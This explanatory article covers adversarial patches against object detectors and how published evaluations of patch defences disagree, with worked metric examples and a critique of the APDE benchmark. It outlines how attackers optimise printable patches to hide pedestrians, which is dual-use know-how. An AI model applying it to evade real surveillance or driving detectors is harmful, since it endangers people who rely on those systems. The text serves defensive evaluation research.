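# How defences against adversarial patches on object detectors are evaluated, and why the evaluations disagree

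## How adversarial patches fool object detectors and how defences respond

An adversarial patch is a visible, localised pattern that an attacker has optimised to make a computer-vision model make mistakes. The attacker pastes it into a digital image, or prints it and places it in a scene, for example on a person's chest. Object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a picture, are a common target because video surveillance and autonomous driving depend on them. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences, but the published tests of them disagree.

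Two evaluations of the defence NAPGuard on the detector Faster R-CNN produced very different results. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average precision of 85.81 out of 100 for people with patches pasted on them. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.08 for people whose clothes carried an adversarial pattern all over. Both numbers can be right because the evaluations used different attacks.

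### What a detector outputs, and how to score it

A detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a class label such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score. The raw output of YOLOv2, an old detector that patch papers still attack, contains several boxes for each cell of a grid laid over the image. Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial YOLO*, write each box as a vector of n + 5 numbers, where n is the number of classes: two coordinates for the centre, a width, a height, a confidence that the box holds an object, and one probability per class. With the 20 classes of the Pascal VOC dataset, that makes 25 numbers per box.

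Most of these boxes cover nothing of interest, and several tend to cover the same object. The detector therefore drops every box whose confidence falls below a threshold. It then applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the boxes that remain. To hide a person, a patch only has to push the confidence score below the threshold; it doesn't have to make the detector classify the person as something else.

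Detectors produce this list in different ways. One-stage detectors, including the YOLO series, SSD, RetinaNet, CenterNet and FCOS, predict positions and classes together in a single network. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, first use a region proposal network to suggest candidate boxes without classifying their contents. A second network then assigns each box a class and adjusts its edges. DETR and the related DDETR use a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. In *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) classify DETR as essentially one-stage, with the transformer performing the role of non-maximum suppression.

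A detector's box is usually judged correct or incorrect by its intersection over union (IoU) with the object's true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a person fills a box 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 25 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 75 × 200 = 15,000 pixels and together cover 25,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the detector's box is 40 pixels too far to the right, the shared area falls to 12,000, the combined area grows to 28,000, and the IoU is 0.43. Under the common threshold of 0.5, the first box is a true positive and the second is a false positive, although a human viewer would probably accept both. A duplicate box on a person the detector has already found also counts as a false positive.

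Average precision at this threshold, written AP@0.5, combines two quantities. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector has found. To compute AP, the evaluator sorts all the boxes for one class by confidence and goes down the list. Here is a test set with four people in it, on which a detector returns five boxes:

| Confidence | Matches a real person? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
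|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.40 | no | 3/5 | 3/4 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Recall rises three times, by a quarter each time, at precisions of 1, 1 and 3/4. The area is therefore 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.6875, or an AP of 68.75. The fourth person adds nothing because the detector never found them. Evaluation toolkits smooth the curve in different ways, which can shift the result a little.

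If patches on the two people whom the detector found most easily make both of their boxes disappear, the list shrinks to a false alarm at 0.70, a correct box at 0.60 and another false alarm at 0.40. Recall rises once, to 1/4, at a precision of 1/2, and AP drops to 12.5. Hiding half of the people removes more than four fifths of the AP because a false alarm now ranks first. For a test with many classes, evaluators usually average the per-class AP values and report the result as mean average precision, or mAP.

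### How an attacker makes a patch

Attackers try to fool an object detector in one of three ways. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object. An appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. A mislabelling attack makes it assign the wrong class to an object it detects. Most of the work concerns hiding people. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe in *PAD* that most patches that can work in physical form target pedestrian detectors.

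The standard recipe produces a universal patch, a single pattern that works across many images. Zheng and colleagues give the objective in this form:

minimise over δ: E[ L( f( A(x, δ, t) ), y ) ] + λ · TV(δ)

Here δ is the patch, x is a training image with labels y, and t is a transformation such as a rotation or a change of scale. A applies the transformed patch to the image, and f is the detector. L measures how well the detector still detects the object despite the patch, usually through the object or class confidence, so a small L means a successful patch. E is the average over the training images and the transformations. TV is the total variation of the patch, a sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ is its weight.

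An optimiser finds the patch much as it would train a network, except that the detector's weights stay fixed and the patch's pixels change. It pastes the current patch, often random noise at the start, onto every person in a batch of images and runs the detector. Backpropagation then calculates how each patch pixel affects the confidence score. The optimiser shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the score, then repeats the process with new images. These steps assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the detector.

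The attacker still has to choose which score to lower. AdvPatch, the 2019 attack by Thys and colleagues that much later work copies, minimises the highest detection score in each image, so each optimisation step targets the box that currently scores highest. Ji and colleagues list three options for the score: the object confidence, the probability of the class "person", and the product of the two. The object confidence gave the strongest attack.

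Three additions help a patch survive printing. The first, averaging over random transformations, is called expectation over transformation. It is needed because adversarial noise computed for one fixed view loses its effect when the camera angle, rotation or lighting changes (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018, *Local Gradients Smoothing*). For person patches, the random changes typically cover position, rotation, brightness, contrast and pixel noise. The second, the total-variation term, favours smooth colour transitions over pixel-sized speckle, which also removes some of the sharp pixel changes that a defence might use to recognise a patch. The third, a non-printability term that AdvPatch adds to the objective above, penalises colours that an ordinary printer cannot reproduce.

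Other attacks keep the same objective but change what the optimiser can alter. A naturalistic patch looks like an ordinary picture, such as one of a dog. The attacker makes it by searching the inputs of an image generator rather than changing individual pixels. A texture attack covers most of an object with an adversarial pattern. Zhang and colleagues optimised the texture of a person's clothes by rendering a three-dimensional model of the person wearing the pattern, from many angles and against many backgrounds.

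A small patch can make a detector miss a whole person. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, attribute this to the way detectors use context. Each unit deep in the network draws on a large region of the image, so a small patch can disturb the internal feature maps over a wide area and even affect objects some distance away. They use the same reasoning to support the most popular kind of defence, which removes the patch before the detector runs and so should prevent both the local and the distant damage.

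### One image through a detect-and-mask defence

Segment and Complete, or SAC, the defence that Liu and colleagues built, is a clear example of the type. Take a photograph of 416 × 416 pixels in which one person fills the 100 × 200 box from before, with a 50 × 50 patch on the chest. Without a defence, suppose that the patch cuts the person's confidence from 0.9 to 0.2. The threshold removes the box, and the person is gone. With SAC in front of the detector, the image goes through these steps:

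1. A segmentation network, a small U-Net, assigns every pixel a probability of belonging to a patch.
2. SAC keeps the pixels with a probability above 0.5 as a rough mask. Say this mask contains 2,100 of the patch's 2,500 pixels, plus 100 pixels of background.
3. A shape-completion step assumes that the patch is a square of one of several sizes (25, 50, 75, 100 or 125 pixels for everyday photographs) and compares every possible square with the rough mask. For the true square, 400 pixels are missing and 100 are surplus, a mismatch of 500 out of 2,500, or 0.2. SAC accepts every square whose mismatch does not exceed a tolerance γ, and the union of the accepted squares is the completed mask.
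4. SAC sets every pixel under the mask to black.
5. The detector, itself unmodified, runs on the edited image. If enough of the person remains visible around the black area, the confidence recovers and the box returns.

The third step guarantees that the completed mask covers the entire patch if the rough mask lies within the tolerance of the true patch, because the true square is then among the accepted ones. SAC starts with a low γ and raises it until some square qualifies. If no square qualifies at the maximum γ, SAC treats the image as having no patch. For patches of unknown shape, it blacks out both the rough mask and the completed mask.

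On Faster R-CNN with 100 × 100 patches, Liu and colleagues report that SAC raised mAP from 14.4 to 45.0, against 49.0 on images with no patch. This strong result depends on the segmentation network finding the patch. The network was trained on 55,000 images with patches made by one attack method, and then on patches optimised against the network itself, which was meant to teach it to recognise anything "patch-like". If the network still classifies a pattern as background, the mask stays empty and the detector receives the attacked image unchanged. A mask that also covers part of the person removes evidence that the detector needs.

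The colour or content that a defence paints over the patch matters less. SAC and PAD use black, NutNet uses mid-grey, and Jedi and DIFFender try to fill in plausible content. In a comparison in the supplementary material of *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, black worked better than grey and inpainting helped some defences but not others, though the choice made no great difference overall.

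### Other ways to find the patch

Every other detect-and-mask defence keeps this structure but uses a different test for identifying a patch. Each test relies on a property that all patches are assumed to share, and this property differs considerably between defences.

Ji and colleagues built their defence, Ad-YOLO, by adding a "patch" class to the last layer of YOLOv2, so that each box has n + 6 numbers, where n is the number of original classes. They trained the detector on ordinary pictures and pictures containing adversarial patches. The original method relies on the retrained detector to detect both the patch and the person behind it, without masking anything. YOLOv2 can do this because it handles overlapping objects well. When Ji and colleagues attacked each model with patches optimised against it, the AP for people was 33.93 for plain YOLOv2 and 80.31 for Ad-YOLO.

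NAPGuard (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a separate detector whose only class is "patch". Wu and colleagues designed it for naturalistic patches, assuming that the harmful part of a patch lies mostly in its high frequencies, the fine detail of an image. During training, the network processes each image along with a sharpened copy, and an extra loss term pulls the internal features of the two together. After training, a "feature shield" isolates the low frequencies, finds regions rich in them, and blurs those regions so that the supposed adversarial detail stands out. NAPGuard outputs rectangular boxes, which fit square patches better than irregular ones.

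PAD needs no training on patches. Jing and colleagues argue that any patch, whatever it looks like, has content largely unrelated to what surrounds it and a different image quality, because it came from another source. PAD measures the first difference with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one window of pixels reduces the uncertainty about its neighbour. To measure the second, it compresses the image again at several JPEG quality settings and records how much each region changes, since regions with different histories react differently. PAD then merges the two resulting heat maps and applies a threshold that adapts to each image. The Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, outlines all the regions in the picture, and PAD blacks out those that fall largely within the area above the threshold. The method is slow, taking about 30 seconds per image when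 Zheng and colleagues measured it.

An older group of defences tests for a single measurable property of the pixels. Local gradients smoothing (LGS), by Naseer and colleagues, is based on the assumption that patches concentrate abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels in one place. It computes the strength of these changes, averages it over overlapping windows of 15 × 15 pixels, and dims the image wherever the average exceeds a threshold. LGS was developed when patches attacked image classifiers, which label a whole image without drawing boxes. A noise patch covering 2% of the image cut a classifier's accuracy from 75.61% to 11.00%; with LGS, accuracy under attack was 70.90%. But the patches in that test lacked the smoothness constraint that most patches against detectors now have.

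Jedi locates patches using entropy, which measures how unpredictable a region's pixel values are. *SpaNN* (2025), a paper on a different defence, gives Jedi's procedure as pseudocode: compute an entropy map, derive a threshold from the entropy of clean images, keep the areas that exceed it, complete the region's shape with an autoencoder, and inpaint the region. Lin and colleagues object that smooth patches can fall below an entropy threshold and busy backgrounds can exceed it. Jing and colleagues add that setting the threshold requires prior knowledge of what clean images and patches look like. IDBD, a related method that Zhang and colleagues tested, proposes regions by entropy and then filters them by pixel gradients.

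Zmask checks the detector's internal features for activations that are extreme compared with those from clean images, measured in Z-scores (distances from the mean in standard deviations). It then traces these activations back to the input pixels and masks them. A newer defence, *AntiStyler*, from the 2026 CVPR conference, masks pixels whose visual style looks "random".

Two more defences in the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, NutNet and DIFFender, use models of what normal images look like. NutNet, by Lin and colleagues, cuts the image into small blocks and passes each one through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder should reproduce clean blocks almost exactly but fail to do so for blocks from a patch. Lin and colleagues split a 416-pixel image into blocks of 13 × 13 pixels, 32 to a side, because the smallest effective patches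 in earlier work were about 1/30 of the image height.

Such an autoencoder would fail if trained only on clean images, because it would learn to copy whatever it received, including patches. Lin and colleagues therefore pasted blocks of random noise into clean images and trained the network to return meaningless noise for those blocks. NutNet's mask includes only pixels that have a large error and lie in a block with a large average error. The network has about 5,000 parameters, compared with a million or more for segmentation-based defences, and is trained without adversarial patches.

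*DIFFender* (Kang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a text-guided diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Kang and colleagues noticed that when they added a moderate amount of noise to an attacked image and then denoised it, the model restored the ordinary parts of the image but not the patch. DIFFender denoises the same noisy image once with a prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt, and the two results differ mainly inside the patch. It averages this difference over three rounds to get a mask, widens the mask slightly, and uses the diffusion model to repaint the masked area. Kang and colleagues tested the method on image classification and face recognition, and other researchers later tested it on object detectors.

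### Defences that leave the patch in place

Some defences leave the patch in the image and try to limit its effect on the detector. Feature norm clipping (FNC) caps the length of feature vectors inside a convolutional network, because patches tend to produce unusually large ones. It doesn't need to locate the patch or estimate its size. APE uses outlying features to find suspicious regions and clips only there. The "universal defensive frame" (UDF) adds a fixed pattern, optimised in alternation with the attacking patch, to every input image.

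Adversarial training changes the detector's own weights by training it on attacked images until it handles them correctly. This takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for SAC, needed about 32 hours on ten graphics processors for each pass through COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and made ten passes. Jing and colleagues consider it impractical for detectors already in service, since every new attack could require another round of training. The kind of attack used in training also matters. The adversarially trained detectors in the clothing study were trained on faint noise spread over the whole image, which changed each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range. Zhang and colleagues knew of no adversarial training method for detectors that was aimed at physical attacks. *PBCAT* (2025) has since introduced one that targets both patches and textures.

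Certified defences come with a proof that no patch within stated limits can succeed on a given object. DetectorGuard (2021) covers hiding attacks only. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a separate component estimates where objects are, and the system raises an alert when this component finds an object that the detector's boxes do not explain. An operator learns that something is wrong, but the system does not remove the patch or restore the missing box. ObjectSeeker is designed to recover the object. It divides the image along vertical and horizontal lines, blanks out one part at a time, and runs the detector on each remainder. If at least one remainder shows enough of the object and no patch pixels, the detector should find the object there. Large or scattered patches can defeat this method by leaving no remainder free of patch pixels.

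### The same name can mean different programs

The 2025 benchmark tested modified versions of several of these defences. To make the methods comparable, Zheng and colleagues turned Ad-YOLO's "patch" boxes into masks and filled them in as they did for the other methods, although Ji and colleagues had designed Ad-YOLO to work without masking. They kept the part of LGS that locates a patch but replaced the smoothing with filling, reasoning that dimming sharp edges does little to a patch already optimised to be smooth. The public code for DIFFender was incomplete, so they rebuilt it from the paper and the available code. NAPGuard in its original form only locates a patch, so whoever deploys it must decide what to do with those pixels.

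These decisions are sensible and are disclosed in the supplementary material. But they mean that the LGS scores in the benchmark and in the original LGS paper come from different programs, in addition to any differences in images, patches or detectors.

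## What an evaluation protocol fixes, and how protocols have differed

Images, patches and detectors are only some of the choices behind a published score. Together, all of these choices make up the evaluation protocol. Before testing a defence, an evaluator has to settle:

- which images to use, at what resolution, and whether to keep all of them;
- which detectors to attack, and whether the attacker optimises the patches against those same detectors;
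- whether the patches should hide objects, invent them or change their labels;
- which attack methods produce the patches, and whether each patch is universal or made for a single image;
- how large the patches are, how many each image contains, and where they go;
- what the attacker knows about the defence;
- how to train and configure the defence;
- what to measure, at which thresholds, and how to average the results.

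Some of these choices take up a single line in a paper. When Jing and colleagues ran LGS as a baseline for PAD, they set its window size to 30 pixels and its threshold to 0.1. Wu and colleagues used 15 pixels and 0.17 when they ran it as a baseline for NAPGuard. The choice of test images also matters. For one physical test of PAD, Jing and colleagues filmed people holding printed patches and kept 1,100 pictures in which the attacks worked relatively well. This made the test harder than a random sample of the footage would have been, so its scores do not measure how often such attacks succeed in practice.

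Papers leave the attacker's knowledge unstated more often than any other choice. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), a paper on a defence that inserts its own patches into the image, is unusually explicit. It assumes that the attacker has the code and data of both the detector and the defence, and every defensive patch generated in advance. Zheng and colleagues considered such adaptive attacks for ten defences, but the original papers had discussed them for only five: SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet.

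### Five defences, five protocols

The table below compares the protocols that Liu and colleagues used for SAC, Wu and colleagues for NAPGuard, Jing and colleagues for PAD and Lin and colleagues for NutNet. The last row covers the certified defence that Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues introduced in *ObjectSeeker* (2022).

| Defence | Images | Detectors under attack | Patches | Metric | Adaptive attack? | Headline result |
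|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1,000 from COCO and 1,000 from xView (overhead imagery) | Faster R-CNN | One square per image, 50 to 125 pixels wide, optimised for that image, at a random position | mAP at IoU 0.5, all classes | Yes | 45.0 on COCO with 100 × 100 patches (undefended: 14.4) |
| NAPGuard | 3,649 made from INRIA-Person and COCO | None | Universal patches from eight attack methods | AP@0.5 for the patch itself | No | 92.24 |
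| PAD | 288 from INRIA-Person | Faster R-CNN and four YOLO versions | 11 patches from three methods: two in the corner of the image, nine on people | mAP at IoU 0.5, people | No | 68.40 to 96.36 on Faster R-CNN (undefended: 3.84 to 74.30) |
| NutNet | Digital images and physical scenes | YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv4, SSD, Faster R-CNN, DETR | Hiding and appearing patches | Average performance relative to other defences | Yes | Over 2.4 times existing defences for hiding attacks, 4.7 times for appearing attacks |
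| ObjectSeeker | VOC, COCO and KITTI | YOLOR and Mask R-CNN | One patch of a stated size, such as 1% of the image, anywhere in a stated zone | Certified recall | The proof covers it | 2 to 6 times the certified robustness of DetectorGuard |

No two results in the last column measure the same thing. SAC and PAD come closest, since both papers report mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. But for SAC protecting Faster R-CNN from 100 × 100 patches, Liu and colleagues report 45.0, while Jing and colleagues, who reran SAC as a baseline, report 96.16.

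Most of that gap comes from the datasets rather than the patches. COCO has 80 classes and many small objects, and Faster R-CNN scores only 49.0 on its clean images. The detector scores 96.13 on the clean INRIA-Person images, where the task is to find people. SAC kept 92% of the clean score in one test and 100% in the other.

The position of the patch may explain some of the remaining difference. Jing and colleagues put these patches, made with the DPatch attack, in the top left corner of the image, where SAC can black them out without covering a person. With the nine patches they placed on people, SAC's score on the same detector ranged from 48.00 to 86.20. Those nine also came from attacks other than DPatch, so the drop cannot be attributed to position alone.

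NAPGuard's score of 92.24 measures how well it finds patches, not whether a detector would find the people behind them. SAC scored 20.31 in the same test, but Wu and colleagues had trained only NAPGuard on their dataset, using its training half. They left SAC with its original training because the dataset lacked the pixel-level masks that SAC needs to learn from.

Certified recall, the metric for ObjectSeeker, is the share of real objects that the defence provably still detects, whatever patch an attacker uses within the stated limits. Xiang and colleagues count an object as detected if a box with the right label covers more than a set fraction of the object's area. The fraction covered is called intersection over area (IoA). If a person fills a box of 100 × 200 pixels and the detector draws a 200 × 400 box around them, the IoA is 1 but the IoU is 0.25, so average precision (AP) would treat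 the box as a false positive. Certified recall is more lenient than AP about boxes and ignores false alarms, but it is much stricter about attacks, because an object doesn't count if even one patch within the limits might succeed. A certified recall of 30% therefore can't be ranked against an AP of 45.

Another problem with the ratios in the table is that they depend on how weak the earlier defences were. According to Xiang and colleagues, DetectorGuard could certify only about 30% of the objects in VOC and 10% of those in COCO, even against a single small patch far from the object. Doubling the COCO figure would still leave about four fifths of its objects without a guarantee.

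Comparisons within one paper are safer, since the defences face the same images, patches and detectors. In Jing and colleagues' Faster R-CNN results, PAD beats SAC, LGS, Jedi and ObjectSeeker on every patch. But the evaluator still decides how to run the competing defences. Jing and colleagues tuned Jedi for some patches because its default settings worked less well. They also tested ObjectSeeker against DPatch, where it scored 4.61 with the larger patch, barely above the undefended detector's 3.84. ObjectSeeker keeps every box the detector finds in the original image and adds boxes found in the masked copies, so it can restore hidden objects but can't remove false ones. Jing and colleagues attribute its low scores partly to its defending only against hiding attacks, so the 4.61 is not evidence that its guarantee failed.

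### APRICOT and GAP, the earlier patch datasets

A public dataset of patched images fixes many of these choices at once. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, released the first public dataset of physical patches photographed in real scenes, to measure how dangerous printed patches are outside the laboratory and to help others develop defences.

Every APRICOT patch carries out an appearing attack, which makes a detector report one of ten kinds of object, such as an apple, a suitcase or a person. Braunegg and colleagues made a round and a square patch for each class and each of three detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet), for a total of 60. They printed the patches ten inches wide and gave three to each of 20 volunteers, who photographed them with their phones in at least five public places. In the resulting 1,011 photographs, the patch typically fills about 2% of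 the image.

In APRICOT, an attack succeeds if the detector reports the intended class with a confidence above 0.30, in a box whose IoU with the patch is at least 0.10. Braunegg and colleagues ignore any box more than twice as large as the patch's box. Ordinary objects in the photographs are not labelled, so without this rule, detecting a real bench under a patch could count as a successful attack. The missing labels also mean that researchers cannot use APRICOT to test whether a defence preserves the detection of real objects. The dataset contains no hiding attacks.

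The APRICOT results for SAC and PAD are the closest the five papers come to a shared test. Liu and colleagues tested SAC on the development set, which has six patches and 138 photographs, using a Faster R-CNN model trained on COCO. The attack success rate was 7.97% without a defence and 2.17% with SAC. Jing and colleagues used the same set, thresholds and type of detector, and reported 2.27% for PAD.

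Out of 138 photographs, 7.97% is only 11 and 2.17% is only three. No whole number of photographs out of 138 gives 2.27%, so the two teams probably used slightly different denominators. SAC also had an advantage, because Liu and colleagues drew pixel masks for the whole dataset and trained SAC on the other 54 patches, whereas PAD needs no training. The test supports the claim that both defences stop most of these attacks, but it can't establish which is better.

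The Generalized Adversarial Patch dataset (GAP), which Wu and colleagues built alongside NAPGuard, instead tests whether a program can locate patches, especially naturalistic ones. It contains 9,266 images, each 416 × 416 pixels, made from the test sets of INRIA-Person and COCO, with 5,617 for training and 3,649 for testing. Its 25 patches, 15 of them naturalistic, come from eight published attack methods. Boxes mark the patches in the images.

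GAP's labels cover only the patches, so testing whether people are still detectable requires the labels from the source datasets. Wu and colleagues sorted the test images into three difficulty levels by how well a plain YOLOv5 patch detector recognised each patch, then used the same detector as a baseline. The hardest level therefore contains the patches on which the baseline does worst, which partly explains NAPGuard's lead of 61.28 points at that level.

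### Four faults in earlier evaluations

Zheng and colleagues designed their 2025 benchmark to correct four faults that they saw in earlier work.

They first object that papers used inconsistent parameters, attack methods and patch positions. The two scores for SAC and the two configurations of LGS support this. To fix the problem, they standardise on pedestrian detection and use the same patches in the same positions for every defence.

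The benchmark paper criticises some papers, citing NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO, for judging a defence only by how accurately it detected patches. This is a fair description of NAPGuard, but Ji and colleagues did report the AP for people when they tested Ad-YOLO. The benchmark uses the AP for people and the attack success rate as its main measures.

They also write that studies often overlooked speed, real-world use, and patches of different sizes and types. The better papers did cover some of this. Liu and colleagues tested SAC with several patch sizes and shapes, and Lin and colleagues report that NutNet adds 8% to inference time.

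Zheng and colleagues' last criticism is that the APRICOT and GAP datasets cover too few attacks and do not sort patches by the detector they were made for, which an evaluator needs to know to run a white-box test on each detector. The point about sorting does not really fit APRICOT, because Braunegg and colleagues break down their results by the detector each patch was made for. But APRICOT covers only three detectors and has no hiding attacks, so it could not have supported the benchmark Zheng and colleagues had in mind.

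### What is in the APDE dataset

Zheng and colleagues therefore built the Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE) dataset. They started with 1,000 images containing people, chosen randomly from the test sets of INRIA-Person and COCO. INRIA-Person's test set has only 288 images, so at least 712 must come from COCO. They padded or resized every image to 416 × 416 pixels.

For a hiding attack, a program pastes the patch onto every labelled person in the image. For an appearing attack, it pastes a patch 30 to 80 pixels long at a random position in an image without people. Because the program places each patch itself, it can produce the boxes and pixel masks automatically, which avoids the manual work that APRICOT required. The dataset has 94,000 images, 1,000 for each of 94 patches. Zheng and colleagues use 56,400 for training and 37,600 for testing.

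The 94 patches are less varied than the number suggests. The supplementary material lists which attack was run against which detector, and the count comes out as follows:

| Attack | Detectors | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| T-SEA, three variants | 11 | 33 |
| Adversarial texture, two variants (TC-EGA and TCA) | 11 | 22 |
| AdvPatch | 11 | 11 |
| GNAP, naturalistic | 11 | 11 |
| DM-NAP, naturalistic | 11 | 11 |
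| AdvCloak | 2 | 2 |
| AdvTshirt, AA, AdvSticker and UPC | 1 each | 4 |

Eight attacks, each run against 11 detectors, account for 88 of the dataset's 94 patches, and five other attacks account for the remaining six. Three of the eight are T-SEA variants, which share one method and differ in the rule that updates the patch at each step. Another two are texture variants, which come from a single paper and differ in whether they use an image generator. More than half of the dataset, 55 patches, therefore comes from two published methods. An average that weights the eight main attacks equally gives T-SEA three eighths of the total weight.

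The naturalistic patches are even less varied, since all 22 show dogs. Zheng and colleagues used a dog pattern for GNAP and a picture of a Pomeranian for DM-NAP. A defence that works against them might do worse against a naturalistic patch showing something else. Appearing attacks, which make a detector report people who aren't there, get even less coverage. The benchmark is presented as covering two attack goals, but AA, the attack it uses for this one, supplies only one patch, made for YOLOv2.

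Repeating an attack on 11 detectors is useful because a patch made for YOLOv2 may have little effect on Faster R-CNN, and a weak attack can make a defence look good. APDE includes at least eight patches optimised against each detector. This makes the dataset better suited to testing defences across detectors than to testing them against unfamiliar kinds of patch.

That limitation affects NAPGuard in particular. Zheng and colleagues trained it on GAP, as its designers had, and GAP contains patches from all five methods at the top of the table. NAPGuard's training data therefore included patches made by the same methods as nearly every patch in the benchmark. PAD and NutNet were not trained on any adversarial patches.

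### What a common protocol gains and what pedestrians leave out

A shared protocol lets readers attribute a difference between two scores to the defences, or at least to the evaluator's versions of them. It also saves work, because a team with a new defence can run only that defence and compare its score with published results. Without a shared test, each team makes its own. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) notes that few benchmark datasets of patches exist and that several groups have prepared in-house collections.

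Results on a popular benchmark can also mislead, because developers may tailor their defences to it. APDE makes this easier by supplying training images as well as test images. Zheng and colleagues recognised this risk and held back AdvCloak, AdvTshirt and AA when they retrained defences on APDE, so that some attacks would remain unfamiliar to the defences.

Pedestrians were a reasonable choice for the standard, given that most physical patches target them. But results on small photographs of people may not carry over even to other photographs of people. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested PAD and NAPGuard on INRIA-Person and on four driving datasets with higher resolution, using patches optimised against YOLOv2. On INRIA-Person, PAD reduced the paper's measure of attack success from 23.25 to 18.02. On the driving images it helped a little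 in two cases and did harm in the other two:

| Dataset | Attack success before PAD | After PAD |
|---|---|---|
| INRIA-Person | 23.25 | 18.02 |
| KITTI | 38.37 | 50.68 |
| BDD100K | 60.04 | 57.32 |
| nuImages | 54.44 | 48.05 |
| A2D2 | 43.12 | 48.40 |

In the high-resolution images, PAD often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and it sometimes masked buildings behind the pedestrians. NAPGuard's AP for patches was about half its AP on INRIA-Person, often because its boxes were too small. APDE fixes every image at 416 × 416 pixels, so it can't reveal these failures at high resolution.

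Other applications need different objects. D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) built their own dataset for *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* by pasting German traffic signs onto backgrounds captured by the vehicle platform they wanted to test. A patch on a flat, rigid sign distorts differently from one on a person, who bends and turns. APDE also lacks overhead images like those on which Liu and colleagues tested SAC.

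The standard setting puts a patch on every person, which breaks the one-patch assumption behind ObjectSeeker's guarantee. Zheng and colleagues had to test the certified defences separately, under tighter limits on the attacker. They leave attacks printed on clothes and cars to future work, so a high score on APDE is no evidence that a defence would withstand the adversarial clothes of Zhang and colleagues.

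## What the attacker wants: hiding, inventing or relabelling objects

Most of the benchmark's scores come from hiding attacks, where a good defence lets the detector find the real object again. Against an appearing attack, a defence has to remove a false detection. Against a mislabelling attack, it has to correct the label on an object that the detector still finds. These tasks need different measures of success, and a defence can be good at one and poor at another.

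### A success rate for each goal

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, defined a separate attack success rate for each goal. Their own attacks spread faint noise over the whole image, but the definitions work equally well for patches. Each compares what the detector reports on the attacked image with what it reported on the same image before the attack:

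- Hiding: of all objects detected before the attack, the share that no longer have any box in the same place.
- Appearing: of all images, the share in which the detector reports more objects than before.
- Mislabelling: of all objects detected before the attack, the share that still have a box in the same place, but with the label the attacker chose.

"In the same place" means the IoU of the old and new boxes reaches a set threshold. An object the detector missed even without a patch does not count as hidden.

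Suppose a detector finds four people in a photograph. After an attack, it misses one, labels another "dog", still detects the other two correctly, and reports a fifth person on empty pavement. The success rate is 1/4 for hiding and 1/4 for mislabelling people as dogs. It is zero for appearing attacks, because that formula only counts boxes and the detector reported four both before and after the attack. The missing box cancels out the invented one. The APRICOT dataset avoids this problem by requiring the false box to overlap the patch.

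The AP for people combines all of these errors. The hidden person and the "dog" both lower recall, and the false person lowers precision. When Chow and colleagues ran each type of attack on a YOLOv3 model, all three reduced the AP of every class almost to zero, so the scores showed that the detector had failed but not which kind of error it had made.

The three attacks work in closely related ways. To invent objects, the optimiser follows the same gradient as for hiding them, but in the opposite direction. To relabel objects, it uses the original boxes with false labels as its target.

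Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, distinguish targeted attacks, where the attacker picks the false label, from untargeted ones, where any false label will do. This distinction affects the scores later in this section. They also describe attacks that invent boxes only to cause delay, by giving non-maximum suppression too many to process. None of the three success rates measures this delay.

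### What a mask removes

In an appearing attack, the detector mistakes the patch itself for a person, so blacking out the patch removes the false detection, and there is no real person behind it to recover. In a hiding attack, the patch usually sits on a real person, and a mask that extends past the patch covers more of that person. A defence that masks too much can therefore do well against appearing attacks and badly against hiding attacks. For example, blacking out every image entirely would stop all appearing attacks but would also prevent the detector from finding anyone.

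PAD shows a milder version of this problem in tests from *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026). With AdvPatch patches pasted into images, Faster R-CNN reached an mAP of 85.49 with PAD and 73.81 with Jedi. Jedi did better when people wore a printed patch one metre from the camera. The attack then succeeded 11.18% of the time against PAD, 2.89% against Jedi and 23.67% without a defence. Wang, Ni and colleagues attribute PAD's weaker result to its masking parts of people's bodies.

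Defences that only add boxes, such as ObjectSeeker, have the opposite weakness, because they cannot remove a false object.

A detector can also falsely detect the mask as an object. Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DisPatch*, show examples from APRICOT in which PAD found the patches and blacked them out, but Faster R-CNN and SSD still detected the black areas as objects. Their own defence, DisPatch, replaces the patch with generated content. A diffusion model repaints the image in two passes, each covering alternate squares of a checkerboard. DisPatch then compares the result with the original, sorts the pixels into two groups by how much they changed, and keeps the repainted version of the group that changed more.

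This sorting always produces two groups, so DisPatch repaints part of every image, even one without a patch. In tests by Ma and colleagues, mAP on clean images still rose slightly, from 93.9 to 95.1.

### One appearing patch, six detectors

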